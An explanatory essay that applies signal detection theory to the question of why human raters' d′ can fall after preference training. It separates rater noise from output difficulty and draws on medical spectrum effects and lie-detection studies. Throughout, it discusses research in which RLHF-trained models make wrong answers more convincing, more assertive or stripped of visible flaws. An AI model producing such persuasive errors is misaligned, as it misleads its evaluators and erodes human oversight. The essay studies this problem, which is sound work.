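# Why a fall in raters' d′ after preference training may mean harder outputs, not worse raters

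## Measuring how well raters tell correct answers from wrong ones

People who use language models, and people whom developers pay to help train them, often have to decide whether a model's answer is correct. Psychologists' standard measure of how well someone makes such decisions is d′ (read "d-prime"), the central quantity of signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s for decisions based on uncertain evidence. The measure matters for preference training, which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of or prefer, because in some studies people distinguished a model's correct answers from its wrong ones less well after the model had been trained this way than before.

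### The judging task

A rater is a person who judges an output, which may be an answer, an argument or a program. The rater sees a question and an output, and either approves the output as correct or rejects it. The study then compares this verdict with a gold label, which it treats as the truth. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. The gold label G is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, the rater's judgment y is also 1 or 0, and the rater succeeds when y equals G. The definition also allows a second language model to be the judge.

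In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Other raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a coding problem, and they could write their own tests and run it. All of them rated their confidence that the output was correct, in steps from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. For the questions, the gold labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. For the programs, a "correct" label meant passing every test in a set that averaged 34 per problem. Gold labels can be wrong. If a faulty program passes all the tests, a rater who spots the fault and rejects it counts as mistaken.

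Each judgment has one of four outcomes:

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | hit | miss |
| Output is wrong | false positive | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that raters approve. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that they approve. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F contain all the information in this table.

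Reporting only the percentage of verdicts that match the gold label can mislead, because that figure depends on how many of the outputs were correct to begin with. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer reaches 90% accuracy without catching an error. H and F are both 1 for that rater, which shows that the rater isn't telling correct answers from wrong ones.

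### From two rates to d′

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of how correct it is. This perceived correctness lies on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Correct outputs seem more correct than wrong ones on average, but both kinds vary, and a slick wrong argument can easily seem more correct than a clumsy correct one. The two kinds of output form overlapping bell curves on the scale. The rater approves any output above a certain point on the scale, called the criterion.

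The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. To get it from the two rates, let z(p) be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the peak for wrong outputs at zero and let both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the share F of wrong outputs lies above the criterion, the criterion must sit at −z(F). If the share H of correct outputs lies above the same point, the peak for correct outputs must sit z(H) further to the right. The distance between the peaks is therefore

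d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion needs a number as well. The usual reference point is halfway between the peaks, where the rater favours neither verdict. The criterion's distance from that midpoint is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out these formulas for psychologists. They can be applied to model outputs by treating a correct output as the "signal" and a rater's approval as a "yes". A negative c then means that the rater is lenient and approves on weak evidence, and a positive c means that the rater is strict.

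Suppose a rater judges 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs, approving 42 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Then H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, so d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2, and c is 0. A second rater judges the same outputs and approves 49 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones, so H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. Since z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is again about 2, but c is about −1. The second rater gets 74 verdicts right, compared with the first rater's 84, and approves about three times as many wrong outputs. Yet under this model, both raters separate correct from wrong outputs equally well, and the second has a lower threshold for approving.

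A d′ of 0 means that correct and wrong outputs seem equally correct to the rater. If the bell-curve picture holds, a rater with a d′ of 1 who compares a correct output and a wrong one side by side would pick the correct one about 76% of the time. A rater with a d′ of 2 would do so about 92% of the time.

A difference in criterion can look like a difference in discrimination. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently, and that this turned out to be partly because the colleagues used different criteria. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. A plain explanation raised average approval of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%, and of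 correct answers from 76.7% to 87.4%. The explanations made the judges more lenient, moving the criterion by −0.39 on average with no clear change in average d′. Someone who saw only the results for wrong answers could have mistaken this for a loss of discrimination.

The formulas give a d′ that is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Testing this takes more than one pair of H and F, which raters' confidence ratings can supply if each step of the scale is treated in turn as the cut-off for approval. If the condition holds, all the pairs should give roughly the same d′. A smaller problem arises when raters approve all the correct outputs or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false positives, and 1 to the number of outputs of each kind, before dividing. For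 example, 50 hits out of 50 become 50.5 out of 51, or 0.99.

### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers differ in which event they count as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that oversee recommendations, counts a hit when the overseer correctly rejects an error. It discusses a 99% hit rate with a 58% false-alarm rate, meaning that the overseer rejected 99% of the errors but also 58% of the correct recommendations. If approval is treated as "yes" instead, the same behaviour gives H = 0.42 and F = 0.01. d′ is about 2.1 either way, but the criterion is −1.26 under the first convention and +1.26 under the second, so a reader who overlooks the difference will mistake a very strict overseer for a very lenient one.

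The same hits and false alarms can give different values for the criterion, c, depending on the formula. Some authors leave out the minus sign. Others measure from a different point. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* measures from the peak of the "noise" curve, which here would be the curve for wrong outputs. In its worked example, 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60 give a criterion of 0.385. Measured from the midpoint between the two peaks, the criterion is about −0.20, which is slightly lenient. A study that reports c should therefore include its formula.

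"Sensitivity" is the most troublesome of these terms. In psychology it usually means d′, as in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In medicine it means the hit rate alone. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate the medical sense with PSA density, the level of a blood marker for prostate cancer divided by the size of the prostate. At one cut-off, the test flagged 489 of 499 men who had significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men who did not. These rates give a d′ of only about 1.05. A stricter cut-off lowered the sensitivity to 72% and a looser one raised it to 99.6%, although the marker was no better or worse at telling the two groups apart.

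In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, so a reader with medical training may take "raters' sensitivity fell" to mean that raters approved fewer correct outputs. If the sentence refers to d′, the fall could equally come from approving more wrong ones. Writing "discrimination" or "d′" avoids the ambiguity. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026) reports both quantities for six examiners reading scans of salivary-gland lesions. It uses "sensitivity" for the hit rate and "diagnostic discrimination" for d′, which ranged from 0.83 to 2.52 across the examiners.

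### Preference training

For most uses, nobody can write a formula for what developers want from a model, so they can't train on it directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that human preferences serve as a stand-in. The main form of preference training is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard procedure has three steps, and the model being trained is called the policy.

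First, the policy produces outputs and people judge them. They usually compare two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better, though they may also judge outputs one at a time.

Second, developers fit a reward model to these judgments. This is usually another neural network, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r(x, y). For paired comparisons, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂:

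P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Third, developers train the policy to produce outputs that score well. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gradually makes high-scoring outputs more probable, generally with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Developers use a reward model to score the outputs because asking a person about every trial output would cost too much. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers several direct methods, which take fewer steps. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward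 model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.

All these versions train for approval or preference, so correctness affects the result only as far as the human judges, or the model imitating them, can recognise it.

### A lower d′ after training

To measure the effect of training, researchers can have people judge outputs the policy produced before and after it. Wen and colleagues did this without telling raters which version had written an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. In one of their question-answering setups, F rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it, and on the programming task it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. A rise in F alone could reflect either worse discrimination or a more lenient criterion. Even a fall in d′ would not show whether people had become worse at judging or the outputs had become harder to judge. Wen and colleagues describe both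 changes in the headings for their main findings, writing in one that RLHF "weakens humans' ability to evaluate" and in the next that it "makes wrong outputs more convincing to humans".

Suppose a study finds a d′ of 2.0 on the untrained policy's outputs and 1.2 on the trained policy's. The raters may have got worse through fatigue, loss of interest or bad habits, or they may have judged exactly as before while the outputs got harder to judge. Because d′ depends on both the raters and the outputs, the fall alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations call for different remedies, since rest or retraining that restores a tired rater may do little for an alert one who faces subtler errors.

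## Why one d′ value cannot say whether the raters or the outputs changed

d′ is a ratio. Its numerator is the gap between how correct the correct outputs seem on average and how correct the wrong ones seem. Its denominator is how much perceived correctness varies among outputs of the same kind. Raters and outputs both affect the numerator, and both affect the denominator. A count of approvals and rejections doesn't show how much each contributed.

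### What goes into d′

Landy introduces signal detection theory with a person who looks down a foggy street and wonders whether someone is approaching. The evidence varies from one occasion to the next, partly because of things outside the observer, such as the density of the fog, and partly because the observer's nervous system responds differently to identical sights and sounds. The evidence raters use to judge a model's outputs also varies for both kinds of reason. Most raters will find a wrong argument that quotes its source fluently more convincing than one that contradicts itself. But a rater who judged the same argument on two different days, and had forgotten the first time, might also find it more convincing on one day than on the other.

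The perceived correctness of one output on one occasion can therefore be written as

x = m + u + e.

Here m is the average for outputs of that kind, m_C for correct outputs and m_W for wrong ones. The term u is how much more or less correct this output seems than the average of its kind. The term e is whatever the rater adds on this occasion, such as a misread line or a generous mood. Vision researchers use the same split. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, one component of the model keeps its value whenever the same stimulus returns, and the other takes a new random value every time.

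The standard deviation of u is the output spread, and the standard deviation of e is the rater noise. If u and e are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation is

S = √(output spread² + rater noise²).

Suppose that u and e are both normal and that S is the same for correct and wrong outputs. The rater approves an output when x is above the criterion, k. The two approval rates then satisfy

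z(H) = (m_C − k) / S and z(F) = (m_W − k) / S.

Subtracting the second from the first removes k and leaves

d′ = (m_C − m_W) / √(output spread² + rater noise²).

Textbooks usually set m_W to 0 and S to 1. This is harmless for a single round of judging, but when two rounds are compared it hides any change in m_W or S, because each round is measured with its own zero and unit.

For a given way of judging, the output spread depends only on the outputs, so it would remain even if a perfectly consistent rater did all the judging. A different way of judging can change the spread, since a rater who ignores style will see less difference between outputs that differ only in style. Rater noise comes from the rater and would remain even if all the outputs of one kind were equally convincing.

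The gap, m_C − m_W, depends on both the outputs and the raters. For wrong outputs to seem less correct, they must contain some sign of the error, and raters must notice it and count it against them. Suppose that wrong outputs contain one misquotation each on average, that correct outputs contain none, and that each misquotation lowers perceived correctness by 1.5. The gap is then 1.5. If a new version of the policy averages only 0.6 misquotations per wrong output, the gap falls to 0.9. The gap also falls to 0.9 if the outputs stay the same but raters check quotations less carefully, so that each misquotation lowers perceived correctness by only 0.9 on average. Even a researcher who could observe the gap directly could not tell from it which change had happened.

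When a study pools verdicts from many people, rater noise also includes the differences between them. Suppose every rater on a panel has a d′ of 1.5 and an S of 1, but some are stricter than others, so their criteria vary with a standard deviation of 0.75. The d′ calculated from the pooled verdicts is then 1.5 / √(1 + 0.75²), or 1.2. A study that recruited a more mixed panel for its second round could therefore record a lower d′ even if every new rater was as good as every old one. Calculating d′ for each rater and then averaging avoids this problem if each person judges enough outputs.

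How much of the denominator comes from each source depends on the material. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, had three people judge which of two small patches of a photographed scene looked nearer. Laser measurements of the scenes provided the correct answers. Each person responded twice to 10,000 different trials, so the researchers could split the variance of people's impressions into a part driven by the images and a part due to internal noise. As the depth within the patches became more uneven, the images accounted for more of the limit on performance and internal noise for less. The images also affected the three people in very similar ways. The experiment had only three observers, two of whom wrote the paper, and judging depth is very different from judging arguments, but it shows that researchers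 can separate the two terms under the square root if they collect more than one verdict per item.

### Two different changes that give the same numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. At the start, the wrong outputs have a mean perceived correctness of 0 and the correct ones have a mean of 1.5. The output spread is 0.8 and the rater noise is 0.6, so S is √(0.64 + 0.36), or 1. The criterion is at 0.75, halfway between the two means. These values give a d′ of 1.5, with H = 0.77 and F = 0.23.

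In case A, training makes the wrong outputs 0.6 more convincing, perhaps because it rewards whatever raters approve. The raters judge as before, but the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.9, and more wrong outputs lie above the unchanged criterion.

In case B, the outputs are as easy to judge as before, but the raters are less consistent, so rater noise rises from 0.6 to 1.46. They are also more lenient, so the criterion drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

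| | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of correct outputs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of wrong outputs | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output spread | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rater noise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.46 |
| Total standard deviation, S | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| Criterion, k | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| F | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

H, F and the d′ calculated from them are the same in both cases, so a researcher who sees only these values cannot tell whether the outputs changed, as in case A, or the raters did, as in case B.

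The usual measure of the criterion, c, can't distinguish the two cases either. It falls from 0 to −0.30 in both, and a fall in c is usually read as raters becoming more lenient. In case A, the raters' criterion stays at 0.75, and c falls only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two means, which rises from 0.75 to 1.05. A study could therefore report that d′ fell and raters became more lenient when the raters did nothing differently.

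Landy notes that a hit rate and a false-alarm rate are two numbers, so they can determine only two quantities, d′ and the criterion. But five things can change between two rounds of judging: the two means, the output spread, the rater noise and the criterion. Many combinations of these therefore fit the same H and F. For instance, the wrong outputs might become only 0.3 more convincing while rater noise rises to 1.07 and the criterion drops to 0.5. That also gives H = 0.77 and F = 0.44, but here the outputs cause some of the fall in d′ and the raters cause the rest.

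Collecting more verdicts of the same kind makes H and F more precise but doesn't show whether the raters or the outputs changed. Confidence ratings may not show this either. In case A, the raters' cut-offs for every step of the confidence scale stay the same. The raters in case B would produce the same ratings as those in case A if each cut-off's distance from the mean of the correct outputs grew by the same factor as S. They would have some reason to move their cut-offs this way, since people whose impressions have become less reliable need a more extreme impression to justify the same confidence.

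Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether the raters or the outputs changed. Case A needs only one change, whereas case B needs two changes of just the right sizes, which is some reason to prefer case A. If rater noise rose to 1.46 and the criterion stayed at 0.75, H would fall to 0.67 and F would rise to 0.33. So when F rises and H holds steady, noisier raters with an unchanged criterion are a poor explanation. But raters who check quotations less carefully are still a good one. In the misquotation example, their carelessness raises the mean of the wrong outputs by 0.6 and changes nothing else, so every number a researcher could record is the same as in case A.

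### Diagnostic tests and the mix of patients

Medical researchers have faced a version of this problem since the 1970s. A diagnostic test's hit rate and false-positive rate depend on which patients take it, a phenomenon called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection and finds two reports on it.

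In the first report, researchers tried the test on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 uninfected patients from its orthopaedic clinic. It detected 97% of the infections and wrongly flagged 3% of the uninfected patients. In the second, researchers tried the same test on the general population. It detected 72% of the infections and wrongly flagged 8% of the uninfected people. The test's d′ was about 3.8 in the first report and about 2.0 in the second. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first report's figures, and a 50% chance according to the second's.

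The patients changed between the two reports, not the test. The hospital comparison was between clearly ill people and people with sore knees, while the general population includes people with mild infections and people with other illnesses that resemble them. In a simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues gave each patient a true value, such as a blood-sugar level, and counted a value of 7 or more as disease. The test estimated this value with some error, which mattered mainly for patients close to 7. They compared two populations in which a fifth of patients had the disease. When the values formed a single bell curve, the test detected 85% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. When the values formed two separate clusters, with few patients near 7, it detected 98% and cleared 99%.

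The effect also appears in real patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which the ratio of the hit rate to the false-positive rate was 17.0 for people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, but 3.8 for people with higher pressure. They prefer the name "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because the variation is inherent in how tests work and doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake.

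A rater corresponds to the test, and the outputs correspond to the patients. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a program that fails a single test and a program that crashes immediately both count as wrong, but most raters will find the crashing program much easier to reject. If training replaced crashing programs with programs that fail on one unusual input, d′ could fall while the share of wrong programs stayed the same. This would be like moving a medical test from the hospital to the general population.

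A chemical test treats every sample in much the same way, so a doctor who sees its performance fall has good reason to check first whether the patients have changed. But a researcher who sees d′ fall can't assume that the raters stayed constant, because raters get tired, learn, lose interest and leave.

### Judges and messages in lie detection

Research on lie detection offers better evidence about people, because psychologists often show the same recordings to many viewers. In a typical experiment, people called senders lie or tell the truth, and others, called judges, decide which. Researchers can then compare how much the judges differ from one another with how much the senders differ.

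Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis of 247 samples, with 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders (the people being judged), found only tiny differences in judges' ability to tell lies from truths. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises the main figures, including reliability. Reliability measures how well people's results on some items agree with their results on others, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The reliability of judges' ability was 0.13, so a judge who did well on some messages was hardly more likely than anyone else to do well on the rest. Judges differed more consistently in how often they believed people, with a reliability of 0.43. The reliability for how easily judges could see through a given sender was 0.67.

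Bond and DePaulo also found that judges who were good at recognising truths were no better at catching lies (the correlation was −0.09). This is weaker evidence against differences in ability than it seems, because differences in criterion can hide them when researchers score truths and lies separately. A trusting judge gets more truths right and more lies wrong, and a suspicious judge does the opposite.

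Law and colleagues tested whether judges' abilities would show up more clearly if the judges couldn't understand the words. They asked 126 English-speaking students to judge 12 people speaking German and then ran a similar task with 117 native German speakers. Neither group showed consistent differences in ability.

Some researchers replied that Bond and DePaulo's experiments used the wrong lies, because students who lie about trivial matters have little to lose and may show few signs of lying. O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues (2009), in *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, compared 31 groups of police officers from eight countries, across 23 studies. Officers were significantly more accurate when the lies had high stakes for the liar. That supports the claim that some professionals can detect lies, but because the comparison is between kinds of lie, it also shows how much their accuracy depends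 on the material they judge.

Comparing police with other people requires showing both the same material. Whelan Wright, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2014), in *High stakes lies*, showed 70 police officers and 37 others 36 videos of people lying or telling the truth in extremely high-stakes situations. The police were right 72% of the time and the others 68%. An earlier meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, *Accuracy of deception judgments*, found an average of 54% across experiments of all kinds. The material seems to have affected accuracy more than who judged it, although the studies differed in other ways too.

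In *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) used more than 45,000 judgments and several messages from each sender to separate the effects of judges, senders and messages. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, while differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. Judges did account for 12% of the variance in whether a message was called a lie or a truth, and for 46% of the variance in confidence. In signal detection terms, judges differed in their criteria and confidence but had almost the same discrimination.

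Most of the 21% (16.8% of the total variance) came from whether the message was a lie or a truth. People who tend to believe what they hear will be right about truths and wrong about lies, so this part could reflect the judges' shared trustfulness as much as differences in how hard the messages were. Only about 4% came from other features of individual messages. More than three-quarters of the variance in accuracy came from neither the judges' general ability nor the messages' general difficulty, so much of it could be inconsistency within each judge.

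Because senders differ, the choice of recordings can also change the result. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* uses simulations to examine this, and warns that experiments with few senders may not replicate. The same problem arises with model outputs. In the example with an output spread of 0.8 and a total standard deviation of 1, suppose a study uses 20 correct and 20 wrong outputs before training and another 20 of each afterwards. Even with unlimited raters and no change in the raters or the policy, the difference between the two d′ values would have a standard error of about 0.36, so a fall of 0.6 would be less than two standard errors. With 100 outputs of each kind in each round, the standard error would be about 0.16.

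### Why raters of model outputs may not be so alike

Lie detection is a doubtful basis for concluding that people are equally good judges and that any fall in d′ must therefore come from the outputs. One reason is that people usually do little better than chance at it. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, people believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. When truths and lies are this hard to tell apart, even large differences in skill have little effect on the scores. Suppose one judge has twice the d′ of another and neither favours either verdict. They will be right 54% and 58% of the time if their d′ values are 0.2 and 0.4, but 77% and 93% of the time if the values are 1.5 and 3.

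Another reason is that raters of model outputs can often check things, while judges in most lie-detection experiments can only watch and listen. A rater who has a program can run it, and a rater who has the source passage can look for the quotation, so programming skill, subject knowledge and patience should all matter. A lie-detection study, *Detecting true lies* (Mann, Vrij and Bull, 2004), gives some support for this. In it, 99 police officers watched videotaped interviews with real suspects. They were more accurate than judges in most such research, and accuracy was higher among officers who reported more experience of interviewing suspects and among those who mentioned cues in the suspect's story. Reading medical images also rewards expertise, and people can differ much more at it, as the wide range of d′ among Pillong and colleagues' ultrasound examiners shows.

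Volz and colleagues measured how much judges differed from one another, not whether their performance changed over time. If all the raters on a panel judged equally well in March and were equally tired in June, there would be no variance between raters in either month, but d′ would still be lower in June.

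## How preference training can lower d′ while raters stay the same

Suppose raters use the same criterion and are equally consistent in two rounds of judging, and any given output would make the same impression on them in both. Training between the rounds can still lower d′ in at least four ways. Wrong outputs can gain features that people find convincing, or lose flaws that people look for. The policy can stop making obvious errors, which leaves the subtle ones. Correct outputs can also become harder to follow.

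### Wrong outputs gain convincing features

Preference training makes some outputs more probable and others less. In an idealised case, a formula gives the size of the change. The usual objective is the average reward minus a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known result about this objective. For each prompt x, the best possible policy is

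new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, if one output's reward is a point higher than another's, training makes it 2.7 times as probable relative to the other as it was before. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so a smaller β means stronger training. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note, multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by it.

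Rafailov and colleagues don't discuss raters' d′. The following derivation applies their formula to d′, assuming that the reward equals an output's average perceived correctness, that this average follows a bell curve within each kind of output, and that training reaches the optimum.

Let a be the average perceived correctness of an output, with mean m and standard deviation s among outputs of one kind. The bell curve for that kind is proportional to exp(−(a − m)²/2s²), and training multiplies it by exp(a/β). Adding the exponents and completing the square gives a constant times

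exp(−(a − m − s²/β)²/2s²).

This is a bell curve of the same width, centred s²/β further to the right. Each kind's mean therefore rises by the square of its output spread, divided by β, and

new gap = old gap + (spread of correct outputs² − spread of wrong outputs²)/β.

This kind of training only shifts probability among outputs that the old policy could already produce, so it can't favour more convincing wrong outputs unless wrong outputs already vary in how convincing they are.

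If the two spreads are equal, the gap and d′ stay the same. The earlier example started with an output spread of 0.8 for both kinds, rater noise of 0.6, means of 0 and 1.5, and a criterion of 0.75. With β = 1, both means rise by 0.64. H rises from 0.77 to 0.92 and F from 0.23 to 0.46, while d′ stays at 1.5. The measured criterion, c, falls from 0 to −0.64, so the raters appear much more lenient although they haven't changed.

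d′ falls only if wrong outputs vary more in how convincing they are than correct ones do. That seems likely for many tasks, since a wrong answer can be anything from gibberish to a near miss, but it needs checking for each task. In the next example, the spread is 0.9 for wrong outputs and 0.6 for correct ones. The means, rater noise, criterion and β are as before, and half of the old policy's outputs are correct.

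| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of wrong outputs | 0 | 0.81 |
| Mean of correct outputs | 1.5 | 1.86 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| F | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| H | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| c | −0.10 | −0.68 |
| Share of outputs that are correct | 50% | 78% |
| Share of approved outputs that are correct | 77% | 86% |

The share of correct outputs rises even though d′ falls, because correct outputs have higher rewards on average. The total probability of each kind changes in proportion to exp(m/β + s²/2β²), which is 5.37 for correct outputs and 1.50 for wrong ones. Raters approve wrong outputs at more than twice the rate they did before training, but there are fewer wrong outputs, so the number that are both wrong and approved falls from about 122 to about 114 per 1,000 outputs.

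The two curves now have different widths, so z(H) − z(F) no longer equals the gap divided by one standard deviation. If we divide the gap by the root mean square of the two total standard deviations, d′ falls from 1.54 to 1.08. Both versions of d′ fall whenever wrong outputs have the larger spread.

The gap keeps shrinking as training gets stronger, and it reaches zero at β = 0.3, even though 92% of outputs are then correct. Training beyond that point makes the policy itself worse, and at β = 0.15 half of its outputs are wrong again. These last figures are unreliable because they depend on wrong outputs that lie three to six standard deviations above the old mean, where nobody knows whether the bell curve holds. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimum (though their β is the inverse of this one). They note that a few rare outputs with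 extremely high rewards can determine the result when training is strong, and that real training only approximates the optimum.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so the relevant spread is the spread among outputs for the same prompt. If outputs differ mainly because some questions are harder to judge than others, the means will rise by less than you would expect from the spread of the whole stimulus set.

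An assertive tone can make wrong outputs more convincing. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or tentatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the tone was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in tentative outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Tone therefore seems to affect how people judge true statements as well as false ones. If training made all outputs equally more assertive, much of the effect would look like raters becoming more lenient, and d′ would fall only if the wrong outputs had more room to change.

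The same applies to length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

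The evidence that preference training spreads such features is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than another company's model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary, since the models differed in other ways. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses that evaluators rated perfect rose to more than 80%, and four kinds of misleading language became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a set of political questions, the increases in misleading language ranged from about 4% to 10%. These results fit the idea that training rewards persuasive language, but they don't show whether the language spread more among wrong answers than among correct ones.

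### Wrong outputs lose the flaws that raters look for

Training can also make wrong outputs more convincing by penalising contradictions, misquotations and admissions of doubt. These signs give raters a reason to suspect an error, and training can remove them without correcting the underlying error.

Suppose that half of the wrong outputs contain a contradiction that lowers perceived correctness by 1.5, and that no correct outputs do. By the optimum formula with β = 1, training multiplies the probability of a contradictory output, relative to the other wrong outputs, by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. The share of wrong outputs with a contradiction falls from 50% to 18%, which raises the mean perceived correctness of wrong outputs by about 0.48. The mean for correct outputs doesn't change, so the gap between the two means shrinks by the same amount.

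Raters seem to penalise visible flaws more than hidden ones. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error and another group rate the overall quality of the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered them much less. Training a policy on such ratings therefore discourages refusals more than false statements.

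Expressions of doubt can help a rater if they appear mainly in the policy's answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by varying how certain a model's explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Training that makes every answer sound equally certain removes this information, so d′ can fall even for raters who use all the information they have.

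*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training and evaluation methods encourage models to guess, because guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. This argument covers more than preference training, as does the evidence in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which compares 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The early models often did not answer the question. Later models, which were larger and trained to follow instructions, much more often gave a plausible but wrong answer. People who checked the outputs frequently accepted such errors.

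The comparison includes pairs of BLOOM and LLaMA models with the same initial training, and the versions with further training avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. BLOOM's further training used no human preferences, so only the LLaMA pairs bear directly on RLHF. The shift from avoidance to wrong answers was stronger in GPT models than in LLaMA models.

How much d′ falls depends partly on whether a study's gold labels count refusals and unusable replies as wrong outputs. If they do, the old policy's d′ will be high, because raters will reject nearly all of these replies. When training turns them into plausible errors, d′ drops sharply. A study that leaves out such replies in both rounds will find a smaller drop, or none.

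Gaining a convincing feature and losing a visible flaw can have the same effect on H and F, but they differ in whether a check that used to find the error still works. If an assertive tone distracts raters from a false quotation, a rater who checks the quotation will still find the error. Checking quotations no longer helps if the policy has stopped misquoting and reaches the same wrong conclusion by leaving out a relevant passage.

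### Training removes the obvious errors

In the examples so far, the remaining wrong outputs are more misleading on average because training favoured the more misleading ones. F can also rise when training only corrects mistakes.

Suppose an old policy produces 100 wrong outputs. Of these, 70 contain obvious errors and 30 contain subtle ones. Raters approve 10% of the first group and half of the second, which is 7 + 15 = 22 outputs, so F is 0.22. Training then corrects 60 of the outputs with obvious errors and changes nothing else. Of the 40 wrong outputs that remain, raters approve 1 of the 10 with obvious errors and 15 of the 30 with subtle errors, so F rises to 16/40, or 0.40.

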